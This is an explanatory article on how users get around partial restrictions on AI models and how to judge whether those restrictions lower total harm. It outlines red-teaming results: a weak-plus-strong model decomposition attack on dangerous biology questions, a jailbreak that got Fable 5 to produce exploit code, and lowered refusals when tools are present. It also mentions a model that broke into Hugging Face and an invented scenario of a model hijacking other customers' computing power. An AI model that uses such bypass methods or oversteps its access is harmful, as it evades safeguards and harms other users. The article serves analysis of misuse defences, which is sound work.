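# Workarounds and User Displacement under Partial AI Restrictions

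## What a partial restriction is and how users get around it

A partial restriction is a limit on some users, features, uses or routes of access to an AI model that otherwise stays in service. The large AI models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude stay in use for months or years after release. In that time, a developer may learn that people are using a model to do harm, or that the model behaves in ways nobody intended. Withdrawing the model would deal with the problem but would also cut off everyone who relies on it for ordinary work, so developers often narrow access instead. They switch off a feature, lower the number of requests a user may make, block certain topics, or reserve some abilities for customers whose identity they have checked.

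*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the responses to AI incidents in 6,893 news entries and separates restrictions on a system's features from limits on where or how people may use it. OpenAI restricted a feature when it changed ChatGPT's answers to questions about personal problems, after criticism of how the chatbot handled users in distress. It limited where people could use ChatGPT when it blocked the chatbot in Italy in 2023, on the order of the country's data protection authority. The classification covers what organisations reportedly did and does not measure whether harm fell as a result. A company's announcement is not enough to establish that harm fell, because some of the people a restriction stops will look for another way to get what they had.

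Users can get around a partial restriction in two ways. Suppose a company offers an AI assistant that can send email, and a user called Victor has it send small businesses invoices for goods they never ordered. The company learns of the fraud and removes the email feature from its chat app. Victor then opens a developer account, connects the same model to his mailbox with a few lines of code, and keeps sending the invoices. This is a workaround, which means continued restricted use of the same model through different prompting or another access channel. If the company had also closed the developer route, Victor might have cancelled his subscription and used a rival's assistant to send the invoices. That would be displacement, a user's move to a different model or service because of a restriction, and the rival's assistant would be the destination.

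The company can in principle detect Victor's workaround, since his requests still reach its own model, but it cannot see what he does with the rival's model. Its records would show the same drop in fraudulent email whether he had given up or switched to the rival.

### The access channels of a modern model

An access channel is a way for people to reach a model, and most commercial models have several. Anthropic offers its Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026, through its own apps and developer platform and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A developer has more control over some channels than others.

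A developer controls nearly everything in its own chat app: which version of the model answers, which tools the model can use, what standing instructions it receives and which accounts can log in. The app is also where the least technical users are. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that an easy interface lowers the barrier for everyone, including malicious people with few computer skills. Removing a feature from the app may therefore stop some of them, even if the feature is still available by harder routes.

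The developer interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests straight to the model. Solaiman and colleagues point out that the developer can still monitor this traffic, cap its rate, and identify and block customers, although thieves can steal the keys that identify a paying customer. But the developer gives up control over the surrounding product, so a customer can write new instructions, attach other tools and rebuild a feature that the chat app no longer has. The restrictions on image editing in the chatbot Grok, which a later section examines, blocked the feature in one place and left it available in others.

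Some developers also sell fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a customer's own examples. Solaiman and colleagues report that fine-tuning can override a model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving certain outputs, such as trained refusal or a filter on requests and answers. They report that this can happen even when the customer intends no harm and never sees the model's weights. A developer can close the service, but models that customers have already altered may stay in use. OpenAI is now winding down self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it turned away organisations that had never used the service, and in July it turned away those that had not run a fine-tuned model for 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the rest. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI lists this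 among its ordinary product retirements, but a closure for safety reasons on the same terms would also leave existing fine-tuned models running.

Many people use a model through a product that another company has built on the developer's API, and never deal with the developer themselves. According to Anthropic's privacy policy, a company that runs an app on Claude is responsible for its users' personal data. The developer may therefore know little about those users, even if it knows the company well. It then depends on the company to block one bad user, and blocking the company cuts off all its users.

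Large cloud companies add a further layer. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe the versions of Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds as hosted and managed by those companies, and disclaim responsibility for the platforms. Anthropic's restrictions can still apply there. Its cybersecurity and biology filters also operate when a customer reaches Fable 5 through Amazon, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns programmers to expect materially more refusals than from earlier Claude models. Some business customers, on the API and on the outside clouds, had arrangements under which Anthropic kept no record of their requests. Anthropic now requires at least 30 days of retention for its strongest models on every platform. Without this rule, requests to those models under such arrangements would go unmonitored.

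Resellers are harder to reach. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models through the seller's own credentials, do not disclose how they obtain that access, and serve regions that the developer excludes. OpenAI, for example, does not offer direct API access in China, Russia or Iran. The paper identifies 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them.

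A buyer at such a shop may not get the model advertised. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three popular services using fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers to crafted questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the test and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official channel and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Fingerprinting gives probabilities rather than proof, and the three services may not represent the other 14. Still, the result blurs the line between workaround and displacement, because customers who believe they have got around a regional block may have moved to a different, weaker model.

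Downloadable weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, are at the far end. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer or a hosting site can take the files down, which hinders new users but doesn't affect people who already have them. Hardware is the main remaining obstacle. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that in early 2025, running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at home took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. But small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 already ran on a personal computer, and other companies rent out access to the large models.

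### The kinds of restriction

The standard list of what a developer can do comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The paper draws on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents and sets out five groups of measures for dangers that are discovered only after release. The table below lists the groups with some of the paper's examples. The right-hand column, which is not from the paper, gives an obvious way around each measure.

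| Restriction | What the developer does | What a determined user can try |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Blocks individuals, groups or internet addresses, or serves only an approved list | A new account, stolen credentials, a reseller |
| By amount of use | Caps prompts, calls to outside software, the number of users or the number of applications | Spreading the work over several accounts |
| By capability or feature | Filters outputs, shortens the text a model can take in, withdraws fine-tuning, limits autonomous action | A jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past safeguards), or a channel where the feature remains |
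| By use case | Forbids high-stakes applications, offers a narrower model, cuts off web browsing and other tools | Misstating the purpose, or attaching the tools independently |
| Full shutdown | Takes the model off the market, powers it off, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review | Moving to another model |

Developers can combine these measures. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that lets outside auditors fine-tune a model and use its full range of abilities, while everyone else gets a version with fewer abilities and no fine-tuning. Claude Fable 5 came out under a similar arrangement. According to AWS, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered harmful requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health in its place. Only a small group of vetted customers received the same model without these limits, under the name Claude Mythos 5. This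 is verified access, which gives wider permissions to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the split in its September update, reserving Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

These arrangements are elaborate because blunt restrictions also stop harmless use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, observes that confining a model to a few users keeps everyone else from using its harmless abilities, and that removing dangerous knowledge could make the model useless to legitimate researchers. One alternative it describes is to offer the model widely and check permissions only when a request involves a capability with both good and bad uses. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes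 using controls to expand access too, giving chosen cybersecurity defenders higher usage limits and more computing power, possibly in return for closer monitoring.

However, any exception to a restriction could give attackers a way in. In one of the invented scenarios that O'Brien and colleagues use to test their framework, attackers use a leaked model to learn how to defeat the filters on a stronger one. The company considers keeping the stronger model open to approved customers, but withdraws it from everyone after realising that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. O'Brien and colleagues also worry about business partners who hold a copy of the weights, and recommend that developers require them to apply restrictions when told to.

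A full shutdown closes the workarounds that run through channels the developer controls. It doesn't reduce displacement and probably increases it, because O'Brien and colleagues expect a shutdown to break customers' applications and send some of those customers to competitors. The speed of a shutdown also matters, because customers need time to choose and test a replacement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for an ordinary retirement of a generally available model, which is enough time to do this, but it reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires. A shutdown can also be temporary. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it.

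All of this assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" on them. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that releasing the weights removes every restriction that operates while a developer serves the model, and leaves the developer no effective way to update the safeguards. Even closed models can leak, it adds, or others can build equivalents. It concludes that restricting individual deployments does little against misuse once a capability has spread. That seems too strong as a general rule, because it assumes that users will go to the trouble of switching, and how many do is an empirical question. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes preventing the problem by offering the most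 capable systems only through hosted or contractual access, with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access. But such a rule binds only the developers who accept it, and users can still switch to a model from a developer who does not.

### Why the reason for a restriction matters

Misuse is harm a person does with a model. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. The same restriction can address either problem, but the results when users go elsewhere are quite different for each.

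Victor's invoices are misuse. The intention is his, and it stays the same when he moves to the API or the rival's assistant. The move changes how hard it is for him to get help, and that help may be better or worse than before.

Suppose instead that the company removed the email feature because the assistant had begun to send messages that users never approved. Olga, an accountant who relied on the feature for payment reminders, reconnects the model to her mailbox through the API. She means no harm, but her workaround brings back the harm the company meant to stop, because she is still using the faulty model. Displacement preserves the harm in Victor's case, but Olga would escape it by moving to the rival, unless the rival's assistant has the same fault.

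Which restriction makes sense also depends on whether the problem comes from the users or the model. In a misuse scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, journalists discover that people are using a model's agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer reduces the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, which is a reasonable exemption because those customers weren't misusing the model. In another scenario, the model itself is at fault. While working on a user's request to develop an antiviral drug, it hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power, and an automatic limit shuts out all but a few essential users. Those trusted users still get irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests. Vetting users doesn't correct the model's behaviour, and the developer has to shut it down.

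In that scenario, the developer then refuses to put its earlier models back into service until it has determined whether they can behave in the same way, and it urges other companies to keep models of comparable size off the internet until a suitable test exists. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some dangers may be common to all models above a certain size or of a certain design, in which case switching between those models would not help the user avoid them. A fallback to an older model, such as from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, also displaces users, but to a model the developer has chosen. This is easy to defend as a protection against misuse, since a less capable model should give a wrongdoer less help. If the concern is misalignment, however, the developer would first have to test the older model for the same fault.

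Some harms come from both the AI system and its user. A chatbot that flatters a lonely person into dependence is faulty, but the person may have come to want the flattery, and may choose their next chatbot because it flatters them too.

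## How to tell whether a restriction lowers total harm

When a company removes a feature, it can see that use of the feature has fallen. To tell whether total harm has also fallen, it needs to know how many users found another way to do the same thing and how much harm they cause that way.

### The basic calculation

After a restriction, each affected user stops, works around it or moves to another model. Let s, w and d be the shares of users who do each of these, so that s + w + d = 1. Let h be the average harm per user before the restriction, h_w the harm per user after a workaround, and h_d the harm per user at the destination. Users who stop do no further harm. Total harm therefore falls only if

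w·h_w + d·h_d < h

The left-hand side is the average harm per original user after the restriction. Subtracting h from it gives the net effect, the change in total harm across all models and services. Dividing it by h gives the leakage, the share of the targeted harm that continues through workarounds or displacement.

The email assistant example can be worked through with invented numbers. Fraudsters like Victor each steal $1,000 a month from small businesses, which counts as one unit of harm (h = 1). The company removes the email feature. Half of the fraudsters give up (s = 0.5). Another 20% reconnect the model through the API and steal as much as before (w = 0.2, h_w = 1). The remaining 30% move to a rival's assistant (d = 0.3), and whether total harm falls depends on how much they steal with it.

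| Harm per user at the destination (h_d) | Harm through the company's own model | Harm through the rival's model | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 (down 65%) |
| 2.67 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 (no change) |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 (up 10%) |

The restriction breaks even when h_d = (h − w·h_w) / d, which here is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67. A rival's assistant could be that harmful if, for example, it sent email faster and nobody at the rival looked for fraud. If workarounds leave harm per user unchanged, the break-even point simplifies to 1 + s/d times the original harm, so it depends only on how many people stop for each person who moves. If only 10% stopped and 70% moved, a destination about 14% more harmful than the original would cancel the benefit.

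The reduction in harm also splits into three parts:

s·h + w·(h − h_w) + d·(h − h_d)

The first part comes from people who give up, the second from workarounds that are less harmful than the original use, and the third from less harmful destinations. In the first row of the table, the parts are 0.5, 0 and 0.15, so most of the benefit comes from people who give up without looking for another route.

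The same formula applies to misalignment, with different values. Olga's workaround brings her back to the faulty model, so h_w stays close to h. If the rival's assistant lacks the fault, h_d is zero. With the same shares of users as before, harm would then fall by 80%, and all the remaining harm would come from the 20% who use workarounds.

### When the worst users are the ones who stay

The calculation so far treats all users as equally harmful. But a few may do much of the damage, and they may also be the least likely to stop.

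Suppose 100 users together cause 100 units of harm. Five of them cause 10 units each, or half the total, and the other 95 cause about 0.53 units each. After a restriction, 90 of the 95 stop, but all five of the most harmful users continue. The number of users falls by 90%, but harm falls by only about 47%, even if those who continue do no more harm than before.

The margin for error shrinks as well. The ten remaining users already cause about 53 units of harm between them, so the whole benefit would be gone if they moved to a service where each did 1.9 times as much harm. Someone who knew only that 90% had stopped and 10% had moved would put the break-even point much too high, at ten times the original harm, and would think the restriction very safe.

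This might happen because a person who makes a living from fraud has more reason to look for another route than someone who tried it once, and probably has more practice at finding one. But a restriction aimed at the people who cause the most harm can have the opposite result. If the company could identify the five and keep them out, use would fall by 5% and harm by as much as 50%, provided they did not continue elsewhere.

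The formula still works if s, w and d are shares of the earlier harm instead of shares of users. In this example, s would be 0.47 instead of 0.9. Shares of harm are harder to obtain, because a developer can count accounts and requests far more easily than it can measure the harm each user causes.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the users whose harm the company wants to prevent, but many restrictions also affect people who do no harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes plans to offer the Astra model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, and to more defenders later. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks with no obvious link to security.

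Some of these losses are themselves harms. If a defender cannot finish checking a program, a flaw may stay open until an attacker finds it. Others are ordinary losses of time and money, but there may be many of them. Suppose the email assistant has 1,000 honest users for every fraudster. In the best row of the table, the restriction prevents $650 of theft a month per fraudster, so a cost of 65 cents a month to each honest user would cancel out that benefit. Preventing deaths could justify much larger losses.

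The calculation also omits the developer's monitoring. Suppose the company's checks had been preventing 40% of the theft that its users attempted. The fraudsters who stole $1,000 a month were therefore trying to steal about $1,670. At a rival with an equally good assistant and no checks, they would steal the full amount, so h_d would be 1.67 instead of 1, and the restriction would cut total harm by 30% instead of 50%. The company would also no longer see the methods these people use, which it might have needed to improve its safeguards.

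The loss is greatest when people move to open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers of such models do not see by default how people use them, whether the model runs on a home computer or in a rented data centre. Companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones their customers run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but there is no such intermediary when a model runs on a user's own machine.

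Developers do not always monitor their models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. When a restriction drives users away from a channel that the developer barely monitors, little oversight is lost.

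The third omission is time. Substitutes improve, so h_d tends to rise after the restriction begins. If the rival's assistant went from half as useful to fraudsters as the original to equally useful, the reduction in harm would shrink from 65% to 50%. The remaining 50% comes from the half of the fraudsters who gave up, some of whom might start again once a good alternative was easy to find. If instead nobody gave up, and 20% used workarounds while 80% moved to the rival, the reduction would start at 40% and fall to zero once the rival caught up. Such a restriction only delays harm, which is still useful if defenders use the time to fix flaws or prepare in other ways.

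### The argument that others offer the same thing

Critics often object that restrictions are pointless because the same capability is available elsewhere. If one company restricts its model, users will switch to a rival's or to one they can download. On this view, total harm stays the same, the restriction burdens honest users, and the company loses business to competitors who may be less careful.

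In terms of the formula, this argument requires that everyone carries on (s = 0) and does as much harm as before (h_w and h_d both equal h). This is fairly plausible for the attackers described in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, the paper cited earlier for its claim that restricting single deployments does little. These attackers are technically skilled, want money, and can run the best AI agents through an API or on their own machines, so they have strong reason to switch. The paper also argues that weaker tools would barely hold them back, because an attacker who can try thousands of targets almost for free can profit from a very low success rate.

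Even attackers who still profit after switching models may do less harm than before. An attacker whose new model succeeds half as often would have to try twice as many systems to break into the same number. Whether that is possible depends on the cost of each attempt and the number of suitable targets. The assumption that nobody stops looks much weaker for people outside this group. Many people who misuse a chatbot have no business plan and little technical skill, and some will give up at the first obstacle. Later sections look at how often people move to alternatives, including in crime and drug markets, and at how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

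The argument is therefore about quantities, and it can be right for one harm and wrong for another. Kapoor and colleagues offer a method for assessing marginal risk, meaning how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The analyst first names the threat and the people behind it, establishes how much of it would exist without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They stress that these six are insufficient to show that open models raise the risk, but that this doesn't make them wrong.

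In the first of their two worked cases, the automated search for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers had long had other tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. In the second, sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop and face-swapping tools already existed, but users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and then anyone could use the result with little skill. Many such models ran on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was not feasible.

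The judgment on software flaws is now out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra is a closed model, so this doesn't measure what open models add, but it does mean that we can't use a 2024 judgment about what AI contributes to hacking to predict what restricting a current model would achieve.

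Judging a restriction requires estimating how much harm disappears when one source of a capability closes and the others remain. That estimate depends on the baseline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the thresholds at which companies consider a model dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

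A model can be far more helpful than the tools of 2021 but no more helpful than a rival's model on sale today. The comparison with 2021 shows that the capability is dangerous, while the comparison with the rival's model is closer to what one company's restriction would change. A fixed baseline such as 2021 also helps because comparisons with current models can miss small increases that add up. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the models already on the market, each developer can call its own contribution minor while the total danger keeps growing.

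### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Developers have written versions of this argument into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its marginal risk clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

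That clause may change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin reports that on 18 August the company announced it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds to Astra.

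The condition about overall risk is harder to meet than it may seem. A rival's release gives dangerous users an alternative, but it doesn't prove that they have switched or that those who stayed would have switched. If some would-be attackers give up when OpenAI's model refuses, weaker safeguards would give them back the help they had lost, whatever the rival offers. To know that lower safeguards leave total risk unchanged, OpenAI would need estimates of s, w and d for the people it worries about.

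Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that early versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of February 2026 dropped that pledge. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

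The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that what matters for society is the combined risk from all developers. In Anthropic's view, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

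The policy puts some checks on this argument. If Anthropic judges that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and goes ahead partly because rivals pose the same risk anyway, it must explain how its models and protections compare with theirs. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the risk report needs approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

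Anthropic calls this a collective-action problem, in which each party has little reason to act alone even though everyone would benefit if all acted. Marginal risk can mislead in such cases. For example, two companies sell equally good assistants, and each has 50 fraudsters who do one unit of harm apiece. If only one company restricts its assistant, all its fraudsters move to the other, and total harm stays at 100. If both restrict, the fraudsters have only a weaker model left, with which they do half as much harm, and the total falls to 50. Each company would be right that restricting alone achieves nothing, even though the two restrictions together would halve the harm.

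If both companies consider only their own marginal effect, neither restricts. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it still allows careful companies to lower their protections towards those of the least careful one. Anthropic's policy also has commitments that favor stronger protections for models able to automate AI research. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay development and deployment until it does. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay until it can make that case itself, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information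 to tell whether either situation applies.

These clauses concern catastrophic risks and have little to do with everyday restrictions such as a missing email feature. But any company considering removing a feature its rivals still sell can reason the same way.

### Safe strong models and unsafe weak ones

The analysis so far has treated the rival's model as a substitute for the restricted one, but a user can also combine the two. A user with access to a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weak model that refuses nothing may achieve what they could not with either model alone.

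*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that safety-trained models refused, that weak models usually got wrong, and that several strong models answered the same way when they did answer. A simulated attacker used the weak model to break each question into harmless-looking parts, asked the strong model those parts, and used the weak model to assemble an answer. The researchers measured uplift, which is the share of questions the attacker got right this way minus the share the weak model got right alone.

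The weak model, a small open-weight model called Qwen2.5-7B, did little better than guessing. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When the attacker combined the two models, the score was about 45%, and further training the weak model to ask better sub-questions raised it to 51%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-5, the same steps raised the score from 3% to about 42%, and then to 46%.

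The gains are this large partly because Brown and colleagues deliberately kept the questions that the weak model failed and the strong models refused. Answering multiple-choice questions is also far short of building a working weapon, and developers have since replaced the models tested. But the experiment shows that combining a weak model with a strong one can work, which weakens the argument that a restriction is pointless because other models are available. That argument compares the restricted model with each alternative separately. Someone making that comparison here would see that the strong model refuses and the weak one is incompetent, but would miss the danger of using both.

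The formula needs care for the same reason. It places every user in one group, but someone who moves to an unrestricted model may keep an account with the original developer and go on asking its model innocent-looking questions. The harm at the destination then depends partly on the original model. A narrow restriction that blocks only openly dangerous requests will achieve less than one would expect from its refusal rate. A broader one, such as closing the accounts of people whose requests form a suspicious pattern, could reduce harm even at the destination, because these users would lose access to the stronger of the two models. Brown and colleagues suggest defences that examine a user's requests over time instead of one by one. These depend on the developer recognising the same user, which is harder when a person spreads the work over several accounts or services.

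### Less harm from one service or less harm in the world

A developer that defends a restriction may be claiming that its own service now does less harm, or that the world suffers less harm. In the invoice example, harm through the company's own model falls by 80% in every row of the table, but total harm falls only in the first row.

Most of the evidence that developers publish supports the first claim. According to OpenAI's framework, a company could argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. These arguments all concern OpenAI's own service, and so do its models' refusal rates. In a set of attempts to get past its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't show where the refused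 users went, though the framework does instruct OpenAI's safety advisers to consider the risk from other companies' models too.

It is still worth claiming that a restriction reduces harm from a company's own product, even without showing that it lowers total harm. A company has more control over its own product than over anyone else's, and may have a duty not to help a fraudster even if the fraudster can find help elsewhere. This claim is also easier to check because the company holds the records, while checking a claim about total harm requires finding out what people did after they left.

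A developer might also admit that its model poses a serious risk but argue that the world is hardly worse off, since rivals pose the same risk. Anthropic addresses this argument in its policy by promising to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

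## Safeguard tests: can the restricted behaviour still be obtained?

Victor's workaround succeeds only if the model will still help with his fraud when he reaches it another way. Developers and outside researchers check this with safeguard tests, in which people or automated programs try to obtain what a developer has blocked. OpenAI's reported 91.5% refusal rate for Astra comes from such a test.

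The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A low rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Testers therefore also record how many hours an expert needs, or how much an attacker would have to spend, to find a jailbreak that works reliably. They also check whether a jailbreak unlocks a single answer or is universal, meaning it works on a wide range of harmful requests.

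A jailbreak's answers also have to be useful to the attacker. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. In one of the scale's examples, a jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. The same jailbreak would rate zero now that every scanner detects it.

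A safeguard test can show that a workaround exists and give some idea of how harmful it would be (h_w in the earlier formula), but it can't show what share of users would take it (w). Testers keep trying because finding a workaround is their job, and most users have no such reason. A jailbreak that took experts six hours to find might never be used, or thousands of people might use it after someone posts it online.

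### The Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the company said more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, creating what it calls a safety margin, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

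SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that an AI hacker soon claimed to have broken the safeguards and that Anthropic disputed the claim. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers separately reported that they had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for 19 days.

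Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had only unlocked tasks within the safety margin, where the blocked tasks are mostly routine defensive work.

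This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. It is weaker evidence about the method, because someone who kept using it might have found flaws that other models miss. Anthropic also had a strong interest in playing the report down. Anthropic says researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

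Before bringing Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't predict how well the safeguards will work against new ones. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities. A user whose request is blocked may therefore still get the vulnerabilities, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, blocking it can't have prevented much harm.

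The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the increase. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that, within days, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and of refusals to answer basic biology questions.

The biology safeguards give a better idea of how much harmless use a broad restriction can stop. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months. In August it narrowed the classifier, which cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Since Anthropic found that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, most of the requests no longer diverted were probably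 harmless, such as questions about symptoms or lab results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for much of their research.

Fable 5.1, the next version, is more capable at cybersecurity, and Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin. The model's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

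### Refusing in conversation but acting with tools

A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry out the same request when it has the tools to do so. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of tests for AI agents. The five test conditions ranged from answering in plain text without tools to having a tool that could carry out the request and an instruction to use it. The intermediate conditions added these changes gradually so that the researchers could see which one mattered.

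All eight models refused less often when told to use the tool. Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate fell least, from 93.5% to 78%. Llama-3.1-8B's fell most, by 84.4 percentage points, from about 94% to about 10%. Encouraging tool use in the instructions had little effect when no tools were available. But when a suitable tool was available, every model refused less often, even when told to reply in words.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but that a request had to register as considerably more harmful before a model with tools would refuse it. The experiment tested refusals trained into the models, without the separate classifiers that companies such as Anthropic add, so the drop in refusals may be smaller on a commercial service. Newer models may also do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful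 requests in agentic settings, such as requests to commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The result means that a company could test a safeguard in its chat app and overestimate how well it will hold on the API, where customers attach their own tools. The API can also be the stricter channel. OpenAI monitors Astra for actions that users have not authorised. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding product Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops.

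Harmful requests can also succeed without any jailbreak. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a phone by reading the screen, tapping and typing. They collected 144 examples of misuse from official disclosures of real violations and expanded them into 1,381 plain-language instructions involving 27 commercial apps. They tested on the full set whether agents refused at the first step, and compared agents' actions on 144 of the tasks with recordings of people doing them. They then had five agents attempt 50 tasks on a real phone.

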